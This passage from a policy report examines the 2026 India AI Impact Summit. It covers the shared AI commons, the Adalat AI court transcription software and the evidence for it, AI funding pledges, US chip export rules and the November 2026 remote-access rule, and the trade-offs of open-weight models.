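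India originally planned to offer more than case studies. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, promised an open-source repository of AI solutions for farming, health care and education, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. A government can install open-source code, but if it only learns from a case study that the code exists, it must then negotiate with the owner. Singh and colleagues say the Commons also aims to provide access to "AI resources and artefacts", but nearly everything they describe is documentation.

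According to CPPR, the Trusted AI Commons includes evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to test a system for fairness before buying it. Free benchmarks would save that government the cost of designing its own, though it would still need staff who can run them and interpret the scores.

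### Are they commons?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources. One of her examples is Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers have shared alpine pastures for centuries. Villagers may send only as many cows up the mountain in summer as they can feed through the winter. They know who belongs, help make the rules, fine those who break them and share the work of maintaining the pasture.

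A collection of documents needs upkeep, even though reading doesn't use it up. Wikipedia is a commons in this sense because anyone may read it, and its editors have rules, ways of settling disputes and a foundation that pays for the servers.

The Trusted AI Commons meets about half of this standard. According to CPPR, it has a small secretariat hosted by India, a steering group that meets twice a year and networks of volunteer contributors, but its members have no duty to contribute. The Impact Commons has less structure. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues were still calling for a permanent institution to run it and stable funding.

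Both will go out of date without regular maintenance. For example, the Africa Judges and Jurists Forum's *India and Kenya Lead the Way* reports that India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts in June 2026. Anyone copying an Indian court project would need to know about them. Benchmarks become less useful once their questions are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little.

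Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* warns of "commonswashing", in which small countries build shared resources in good faith and large AI companies use them as free training material. This is a serious worry for speech recordings but a minor one for the two summit commons, since case studies and testing tools are of little use for training a model.

### Entries, countries and users

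As of December 2026, neither commons appears to publish its number of entries, contributing countries or users. The best available figure is the number of endorsements for the Trusted AI Commons, from 22 countries and UNICEF, but an endorsement does not show that a government uses the collection. These endorsements also came before the tools were collected, as organisers were still inviting developers to submit them until 31 March. The IndiaAI page of summit outcomes lists the framework for the Trusted AI Commons but not the Impact Commons.

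The ITU runs a similar collection of AI projects. Its *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025) reports that the ITU selected 160 of 234 submissions from 32 countries. An earlier ITU platform connected people who had problems to people who had AI solutions. The ITU's page for it, *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*, describes the platform in the past tense.

### Adalat AI in Indian courts

The Impact Commons entry that Singh and colleagues discuss is about Adalat AI, an Indian nonprofit that makes software for courts. Its co-founder Arghya Bhattacharya says in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) that about 90% of Indian courts have no stenographer, so judges write down testimony by hand while everyone waits. Adalat AI's software transcribes speech as people talk, manages case files and searches long documents. The High Court of Kerala told all its lower courts to use the software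 for witness statements from 1 November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025).

According to the entry, African courts could copy the project because they share India's common-law history and the system needs few resources. Bhattacharya also makes the legal argument, using the example that Section 420 covers theft in both India and many African countries. He is wrong about India, where Section 420 covered cheating until a new criminal code replaced the old one in 2024. The general point is sound, because courts in former British colonies share much of their vocabulary and have many of the same delays.

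However, legal terms are a small part of what a witness says. In Kerala, early trials produced transcripts full of errors because the software did not recognize Malayalam speech well enough, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*. Adalat AI had to release a better Malayalam version and hired native speakers in several states to deal with dialects. A court in Ghana or Nigeria would need the same work for its own languages and accents, most of which have much less recorded speech for training the software.

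The resource argument is also weaker than it looks. Stanford Social Innovation Review puts Adalat AI's running costs at ₹20–30 million a year (roughly $240,000 to $360,000), which donors cover so that Indian courts pay nothing. Across 4,000 courtrooms, that is only $60 to $90 each. But Bhattacharya said in October 2025 that the team had about 30 people. The budget would therefore allow at most about $12,000 per person, even with nothing spent on GPUs, so the figure is probably out of date.

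Much of the work is training people to use the system. Adalat AI sends lawyers from district to district to teach judges, some of whom first have to learn how to use a browser. Indian courts refused to use the system unless it ran on servers in India, and an African judiciary with the same policy would need GPUs in its own country.

### What the evidence shows

A judge in Patna told ThePrint that he now disposes of eight cases a day, up from four. Bhattacharya says judges who took three witness statements a day now take six to eight. These reports suggest a gain in speed, but they come from the supplier and a judge who likes the product.

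A randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which courts get the software, would be much better evidence. Stanford's summary of Bhattacharya's talk says such trials have already shown productivity doubling or tripling, but in the transcript on the same page he says the full trial is still under way. *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, a project page from J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, describes a pilot with 80 courtrooms in the state of Odisha and plans for a statewide trial, but gives no results for either.

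Supporters also say the software shortens cases by 30–50%. Fast Forward's *Utkarsh Saxena Brings AI to the Courtroom* says this has already happened, but Bhattacharya presented it as the expected effect of giving the software to every judge in the country. Faster typing alone wouldn't necessarily shorten cases that much. If taking down testimony fills half of a judge's day, doing it twice as fast frees a quarter of the day, but a case will still stall when a lawyer or witness fails to appear.

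Accuracy matters as much as speed. Adalat AI's chief legal officer told ThePrint that the software was 95% accurate when sceptical judges tried to confuse it. At that rate, a 1,000-word witness statement would contain about 50 mistakes, one of which could be a missing "not". The software keeps the audio, so a typist can check the text later. J-PAL's trial will measure the quality of judgments as well as the number of cases closed, but its published plan does not mention transcript errors.

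A different court tool has stronger evidence behind it. In Pakistan, researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups, some of which received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches laws and past rulings. Courts with trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year per district, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Judges who had lessons designed around the tool were also more likely to adopt it and keep using it. This supports Adalat AI's emphasis on training, but it is not evidence about the quality of Adalat AI's transcription.

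### The pilots in Africa

Accounts differ on how far Adalat AI has expanded in Africa. Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that it had expanded to Ghana and started pilots in Nigeria and Kenya. Yet in October 2025 Bhattacharya said it was "in talks" with Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia. Six months later, Singh and colleagues wrote that African pilots were in progress, but didn't name a court. Perhaps the early projects were very small or never got past an agreement. None of these accounts gives results or the number of courtrooms involved, so the claim that the system will work in Africa is still a prediction.

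African courts have other options. PPDC, a Nigerian organisation, has built its own transcription and scheduling system with support from the US State Department. The system was already running in six states when HumAngle reported on it in *PPDC Unveils Court Management Technology to Improve Justice Delivery in Nigeria*. A Nigerian chief judge would learn more from comparing PPDC's system with Adalat AI's on local recordings than from reading about Adalat AI's success in India.

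### Recording what went wrong

Singh and colleagues recommend adding "failure stories" to the Impact Commons: projects that missed their goals, harmed users or simply stopped. The recommendation implies that the Commons does not collect these systematically, and the Commons' focus on proven benefits would tend to exclude them. For an African court, the most useful thing to know about Adalat AI may be its trouble with Malayalam. Missed targets would also be useful to know about. DRK Foundation, a donor, wrote that the organisation was on track to reach half of India's courts by the end of 2025, but that October it was in 10–15% of them.

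BMZ's *Lessons Learned of FAIR Forward* (2026), from a German government programme, shows that an official body can publish this kind of information. It reports that requiring applicants to release their work as open source reduced participation in one of the programme's projects. It now advises organisers to offer help with open-sourcing instead, which someone planning a similar competition can do immediately.

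*What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) argues that India likes repositories because they let it lead the Global South without taking sides between great powers. India had already set up one for digital public infrastructure and proposed another for cybersecurity. Basu cautions that listing a good practice does not replace the technology transfer and money needed to adopt it, and wants such collections to include criticism. Governments have little reason to submit their own failures to an international showcase, but outside reviewers could add criticism if they were allowed to contribute to the Commons.

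### Who would pay

Maintaining the Impact Commons would cost very little. If it had 160 entries, as the ITU's collection does, and each took two working days a year to check, two people could check them all. Helping countries adopt what they find there would cost far more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that India had proposed a shared funding facility for the two commons before the summit, but the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs does not include one.

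The largest public proposal came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called at the summit for a global fund to help developing countries pay for AI skills, data and affordable computing power. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, and was still asking for contributions. The target is modest for its purpose, since the fund would have to divide about two and a half times the IndiaAI Mission's budget among more than a hundred countries.

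Current AI, the public-interest partnership that Martin Tisné founded, has firmer backing. It started at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, and hopes to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years. The money is for grants and other support for public-interest work, such as open datasets and software, so recipients would not have to earn a commercial return. But the remaining $2.1 billion was only a fundraising goal at the launch, and the $400 million figure measures commitments, not how much money has reached projects.

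Microsoft's figure is much larger and mostly a different kind of spending. The company said in February 2026 that it was on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. It also reported spending more than $8 billion there on data centres in its previous financial year, and more than $2 billion on grants, donated technology, training and discounts. Five more years at that rate would total about $50 billion, so the announcement may not represent an increase in spending.

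| | Headline figure | Spent or promised | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN global AI fund | $3 billion | A target, with no money promised at the time of the appeal | Public-interest funding |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million promised at launch; the rest a goal | Mainly grants |
| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 | Over $10 billion spent in the year before the announcement; the $50 billion is a projection | About four-fifths commercial, at that year's rate |

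Even the smaller part of Microsoft's spending is not all grants. It includes discounts on Microsoft software, which also win customers. Most of the money announced in New Delhi also has a commercial purpose. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, pledged $110 billion over seven years, according to Singh and colleagues. That is about 37 times what Guterres asked for. Investors expect to earn that money back from the data centres' users.

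Commercial investment can still widen access. A nearby data centre shortens delays and lets a customer keep sensitive records in the country, which removes two of the obstacles that MAITRI would face. A court in Accra could run a transcription system on rented GPUs without buying any. But the court would have to pay the rent every month, and Microsoft's data centre, unlike a grant, would not help cover it.

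## United States chip export controls and the American AI Exports Program

A data-centre company in Hyderabad that can afford AI chips may still need the US government's permission to get them. American companies design the most widely used AI chips, and US export rules apply to these chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and ships them directly to India. The rules restrict who can buy the chips and, since 19 November 2026, which customers the owner can serve with them. Any pool of chips that several countries share, including the one India proposes in MAITRI, would have to comply with these rules.

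### How the rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It rates each chip by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion calculations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

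BIS also calculates a chip's "performance density" by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimetres. A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could link together in large numbers. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of only about 1,900, but its small area gives it a density of about 6.6. The L4s in India's pool are therefore in the same legal category as its H100s.

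Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the buyer. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales to China. A year later it added more countries and began to consider who owns the buyer. Selling these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now requires a licence, wherever the chips will go. The same applies to Macau and every other country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group has long included Sudan and Somalia, so the restriction also affects some very poor countries.

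The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated the ownership requirement in its May 2026 guidance. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the phrase, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out.

### The three tiers of January 2025

A week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Biden officials indicated they had consulted Donald Trump's incoming team, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

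The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its approach to chip exports in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). India's charter also uses the word "diffusion", but India wanted to speed up the spread of AI, while BIS wanted to control it. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and that every cluster abroad creates some risk of theft or resale to China. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. BIS also accepted that countries need large numbers of chips to get the full economic benefit of AI, so it decided to relax the licence requirement more for countries it trusted more.

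The result was what most people called three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with little more than a signed certificate about how they would use them.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing strict rules.
- Everyone else was in the middle, including India, Kenya and several EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

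Each country in the middle tier had a total cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That equals just under 50,000 H100 chips, which matches the figure commonly used in news reports. BIS could double a country's cap if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

BIS said the caps would let countries develop all but the most advanced models. The rule placed no new limits on using American models through an app or a programming interface, so an Indian hospital could have used the best American chatbot as freely as a British hospital could. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

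### India's chip target and the cap

India wants 100,000 GPUs in its subsidised pool by the end of 2026. The cap was on computing power, and India's chips vary widely in power, so that many GPUs would not necessarily amount to twice the cap.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | 100,000 chips as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 1,900 | 25% |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 63% |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 200% |
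| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 456% |

The H100s and H200s from India's first round of bids have a combined TPP of about 227 million, or 29% of the cap. India has not published a full breakdown of the later chips, so it is unclear how much of the cap the whole pool would use. The cap would also have covered chips that Indian companies bought outside the government scheme.

However, the rule had large exceptions. A company or university could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. If each of the 15 providers in India's scheme had used the full exception in 2025, 2026 and 2027, together they could have imported 76,500 H100s while needing nothing from BIS except a record of the shipments.

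Companies could also apply for approved status, which came with a separate allowance. By the end of 2026, one approved Indian company could have had about 270,000 H100s in India, more than five times the national cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these allowances to trail the largest clusters it expected by about a year. Applicants had to meet strict conditions on ownership, supply chains, staff and computer security, according to an official BIS FAQ.

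The rule would therefore probably not have stopped India from reaching its target. It would have had a larger effect on who owned the chips. With a single approval, a cloud company from the United States or one of the eighteen partners could have built data centres almost anywhere, putting up to 7% of its total computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could have brought 70,000 to India, while an Indian competitor would have needed its own approval to match that. The members of India's working group who worried about depending on foreign-owned infrastructure would have had good reason to object.

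None of this applied in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### The American offer in New Delhi

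Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation in New Delhi. He told the summit that the withdrawn rule had "prevented AI exports" and put India in a second tier. The rule did put India in that tier, but BIS never enforced it, so it could have prevented few exports.

Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy should be local because it has to serve particular people, and that international bodies preoccupied with risk leave developing countries out of the AI economy. He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "atmosphere of fear".

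Kratsios offered "real AI sovereignty" in place of global rules, defining it as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He said that no country can build every part of an AI system by itself, and that any country that tries will fall behind. In his view, countries should buy the best available parts now, which he said are American, while their own companies develop alternatives.

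The first step of this argument is sound, because even American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. The last step is a sales pitch, though India's own choice of chips suggests that the country largely agrees with it.

Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It promotes complete packages of American technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions to the program that Kratsios announced.

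Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that country buys. An American-built data centre in India might, for example, come with Sarvam AI's models installed. This would give Sarvam customers, while American companies would supply the more expensive layers, such as chips and servers.

The US Tech Prosperity Corps, often called the "Tech Corps", will be part of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service. It will send people with technical skills to help countries use AI in public services such as health care and farming. This addresses the shortage of expertise that Saurabh Garg called harder to fix than a shortage of equipment, although the volunteers will stay only temporarily. A fourth initiative concerns technical standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

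There is also financing, but neither the speech nor the release gives an amount. Both mention the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation and a new fund at the World Bank. Kratsios adds the US Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, while the White House adds the State Department and the Small Business Administration. The Export-Import Bank helps foreign customers buy American goods, mainly with loans and guarantees. The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives grants, but only to a limited number of poorer countries. The Small Business Administration supports US businesses, so its help would go to the sellers.

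### India joins Pax Silica

On 20 February 2026, during the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a group of countries that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind the group, was in the White House delegation in New Delhi.

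Membership signals that Washington sees India as a partner, about a year after the January 2025 rule left it off the list of eighteen countries. It may also attract investment in Indian chip factories and mineral processing. But it does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was one of the first members, and in November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going there.

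### The case for the offer

The best argument for the American offer is that it could deliver working systems soon. Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That is almost 600 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, and no developing country could match that spending. Buying a small share of what it produces is much cheaper than starting from scratch.

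By Kratsios's count, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Under the exports program, foreign customers would own the equipment instead of just subscribing to a chatbot. "They build it; it's yours," he told the summit. A government could then keep sensitive records within its borders and fine-tune open models in its own languages.

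Unlike India's charter and MAITRI, the program also has lenders. A government that borrows for chips it doesn't use will be worse off, because it still has to repay the loan. But a health ministry that knows what it wants to run and can't afford the equipment up front would get more practical help from a loan than from another declaration.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the restricted chips they were barred from buying. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally import American chips and let a company in Beijing train models on them.

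The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap on 19 November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. As before, a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS considers each licence application individually.

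"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, far too few to train a frontier model in late 2026 but still a useful amount. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100. On 760 of those chips, it would have taken five months instead of two.

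The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use, but apparently not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year, or 6.1 million GPU-hours, without triggering it. If it rented 1,000 for one week, it would use only 168,000 GPU-hours, but the data centre would need a licence. The rule makes sense if the aim is to prevent large, fast training runs. It is less effective against a company that is willing to train slowly or mainly wants to run finished models.

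Other parts of the rule make it harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one.
- The rule covers chips already abroad. If an owner later starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
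- Operators have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

Commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks products on a shopping site, are exempt. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for that purpose without a licence, but the data centre's operator would need a way to check that the retailer was not also training a chatbot.

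The case for the rule is that a rented chip does the same work as a purchased one, so controlling only purchases made little sense. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the change as aligning the treatment of rented and purchased chips. Policy on direct sales to China has loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. A Chinese company may therefore now face similar paperwork to buy H200s for use in Shanghai or to rent a large number of them in Kuala Lumpur.

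### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, with an exception for American companies. BIS considers the risk of resale to China unusually high in these countries. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

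The rule also restores older licence requirements for two groups of countries. One has long included Egypt, which co-chairs the working group on AI resources with India and Kenya. India and Kenya are in neither country group, so both can import chips for their own use without a licence. But the Commerce Department can add countries, and BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens such governments with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

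Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if they report the shipments to BIS. A Brazilian cloud company needs a licence for the same chips. BIS can defend the difference because it has more power over American companies and can punish them more easily. But the January 2025 rule also made it easier for large foreign cloud companies to build in a developing country than for local ones, so both administrations ended up favouring American providers even though they disagreed publicly about diffusion.

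### What Congress may add

Congress may go further by giving BIS explicit power over rented computing. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post from a data-centre contractor. Explicit power could matter in court, because BIS said for years that renting was not exporting, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new claims about past arrangements "contestable".

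In mid-November, while a chip bill was still pending in the Senate, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. At that point the defence bill had changed nothing for data centres in India or elsewhere.

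### Dependence on the United States

Critics of the American offer say it replaces one kind of dependence with another. A country that buys an American data centre relies less on foreign cloud companies, but it still needs American suppliers and US permission to replace the chips, as India does for its chip pool.

The November rule supports this objection more strongly than anything in Kratsios's speech counters it. BIS released the text on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with a short grace period for some shipments already on their way. A company in Indonesia that had planned a data centre around Nvidia chips then needed a licence for them. The policy has changed twice in two years, and India has kept its access but had no vote on either change.

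The rule also weakens the promise that "it's yours", because the US government keeps a say in who uses chips that another company owns. An Indian company that has paid for its chips in full now needs American permission before it rents more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese customer. The restriction still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server.

The effect of this restriction depends on what the buyer wants to do. A Kenyan ministry that needs a hospital system has no reason to serve Chinese AI companies, so the restriction barely affects it. The ministry faces a more serious risk that policy will change before it needs new chips. A data-centre company that hopes to sell computing power across Asia immediately loses potential customers. It also has to check who owns the remaining ones, which is a greater burden for a small provider than for Amazon or Microsoft.

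The alternatives also have drawbacks. Buying Chinese chips would make India dependent on China, and American officials could treat India as a greater risk for relying on them. Waiting for an Indian chip would leave India's startups without good hardware for years. A more practical option is to buy American chips but keep the software and models that run on them replaceable, for example by using open-weight models and software that works on several makers' hardware. American rules may make part of this harder, because they could also slow the release of Chinese open-weight models.

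### Three users of a shared pool in India

Suppose an Indian company offers 2,000 H100s through MAITRI, and three organisations apply to use them: a university in Kenya, an Indian startup partly owned by a Chinese company, and a company based in China.

The Kenyan university is headquartered in Kenya and has no Chinese parent, so the November rule does not limit how many chips it can use, and it could use all 2,000. The same would be true of an Egyptian university, even though sending the chips to Egypt would require a licence. Borrowing computing time in India could therefore be legally simpler for Egypt than building its own pool, which is a better argument for MAITRI than most of those its supporters have made.

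The answer changes if the Kenyan university is working with a Chinese partner. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the university could not pass 1,000 chips on to a Chinese company. A joint research project is harder to judge. If a Chinese company's engineers designed the model and the university ran the training, BIS might decide that the computing power was "for" the Chinese company. That seems unlikely if the two sides only wrote a paper together.

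The Indian startup is the most difficult of the three. Its headquarters are in India, so the licence requirement depends on whether the Chinese company is its ultimate parent. The Chinese company almost certainly isn't the parent if it holds a 10% stake with no special rights, and almost certainly is if it holds 80%. If it holds 40% and chooses most of the directors, the provider would need legal advice or an answer from BIS. The duty to check for "any" Chinese ownership adds to the confusion, because an operator has to look for small stakes that may not lead to a licence requirement.

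A second rule, the Affiliates Rule, could also affect the startup. In September 2025, BIS used it to extend its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by businesses already on it. If the startup's Chinese owner were blacklisted, the rule could apply to the startup even if it wanted only a few chips. The United States then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), so the provider would have to check whether the rule is back in force.

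Even if the startup counts as Chinese, it may not want enough chips to reach the threshold. A request for 64 H100s comes to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. Wiley describes it as computing power for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster as computing power for "companies". If BIS adds customers together, a dozen startups with 64 chips each would put the data centre over the threshold.

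The provider can rent the Chinese company up to about 760 H100s without a licence under the November rule, provided the company is not on a blacklist and plans no military or other prohibited use. The provider would need a licence to rent it all 2,000, unless the chips were only for product recommendations. Failing to ask who the customer was would not excuse the provider, because "knowledge" in US export law includes deliberately ignoring obvious signs.

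This matters in practice for India because it plans to let providers rent out idle chips abroad, and Chinese companies short of chips are obvious customers. The new rule does not forbid the plan, but careless providers could lose access to American chips, and BIS could respond by adding India to the list of five.

If MAITRI is a website that sends each user to one provider, BIS would probably treat the data centres behind it as separate. If it automatically moves jobs among data centres in several countries, BIS may treat them as linked, and would then count a Chinese user's chips in India and Kenya towards the same threshold. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so India can still ask, before the platform is built, how BIS would treat it and whether small customers would be counted together.

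## Releasing model weights openly

The New Delhi declaration supports openness in one phrase, in its section on economic growth. Signatories agreed that "open-source AI applications" could help AI spread across sectors "where appropriate", according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The declaration does not mention model weights, and an application can be open source while the model it uses is closed. For example, a Kenyan clinic could download the code for an appointment chatbot that sends every message to a private American model, and the chatbot would stop working if the American company withdrew its service.

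### What leaders and developers said

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, went much further than the declaration. He criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it confidentially, according to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). "We believe AI will benefit the world only when it is shared," he said, adding that millions of young people could make open code safer. Neither he nor the declaration mentioned weights.

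Saurabh Garg gave a more practical reason for openness. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he told the session on public-interest AI that open-source, modular systems would help countries adapt AI without becoming dependent on a supplier. In *Democratising AI*, a collection from the Indian think tank ORF, Chandola and Sarma (2026) likewise list avoiding "vendor lock-ins" as an aim of the IndiaAI Mission.

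MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *PM Calls for Human-Centric AI at India Summit* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that "big tech has gotten even bigger" and that chips had become a matter of geopolitics. Open weights are one possible answer, but the remarks quoted in the article don't include that proposal.

The American offer of chips, cloud services and models, as Brookings describes it, does not depend on open weights, because an American company could run a closed model in a local data centre. But the Trump administration favours open weights, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such releases, partly so that American models would become the world's standard.

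The thirteen developers that made voluntary commitments in New Delhi promised usage statistics and language tests, but nothing about weights. A joint promise on weights is unlikely because their practices differ so much. Sarvam AI has released its large models, Anthropic keeps its weights private, and Google and OpenAI have released smaller models while keeping their best ones closed.

### What a country gets when it downloads a model

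The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the main benefits of releasing model weights openly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. They can adapt it, they pay only for computing power, and the developer cannot change or retire their copy.

The last benefit became more valuable in June 2026, when the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A decision like that would not have affected a hospital running downloaded weights on its own chips.

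Adaptation can improve a model considerably. Wu (2026), in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the American legal AI company Harvey further trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 for about two months, using some 1,750 simulated legal work environments. The adapted model completed nearly twice as many broad legal tasks as the original. An Indian or Ghanaian team could do the same with local court work, but would first have to create the practice tasks and find the GPUs.

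Open-weight releases rarely include the training data. Without it, a ministry cannot find out how much Santali text the model learned from, or retrain the model without a bad source. The model also comes with its tokeniser. If the tokeniser splits a language into many tokens, running the model in that language stays expensive unless someone extends the tokeniser and trains the model on more text. A few developers do publish their training data, including the American nonprofit Ai2 for its OLMo models.

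Open weights also come without support, so a ministry running its own copy of a model needs engineers on call to fix failures that the supplier of a closed service would have to fix. The ministry needs a lawyer too, because some developers' licences restrict what users may do with the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts Google's Gemma 4 in this category.

A country without chips can still benefit by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company. About 19 companies offer the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 29 offer GLM-5.3, according to *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. If one host raises its price or drops a customer, the customer can move to another and keep the same model. However, the customer would have to send its data off-site, possibly to another country.

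Renting an open-weight model can cost almost as much as renting a closed one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the open-weight Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in its tests, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.32 and $0.04.

### How much memory the models need

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Their size in bytes is the number of weights, or parameters, times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits needs 140 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB, so the model needs two of them, which leaves 20 GB for working memory. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the chips are processing, and the amount needed grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

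Developers can shrink a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB and fits on one 80 GB H100. A model with a trillion parameters still needs 500 GB, or at least seven H100s. Servers usually hold eight, so the buyer needs a whole server.

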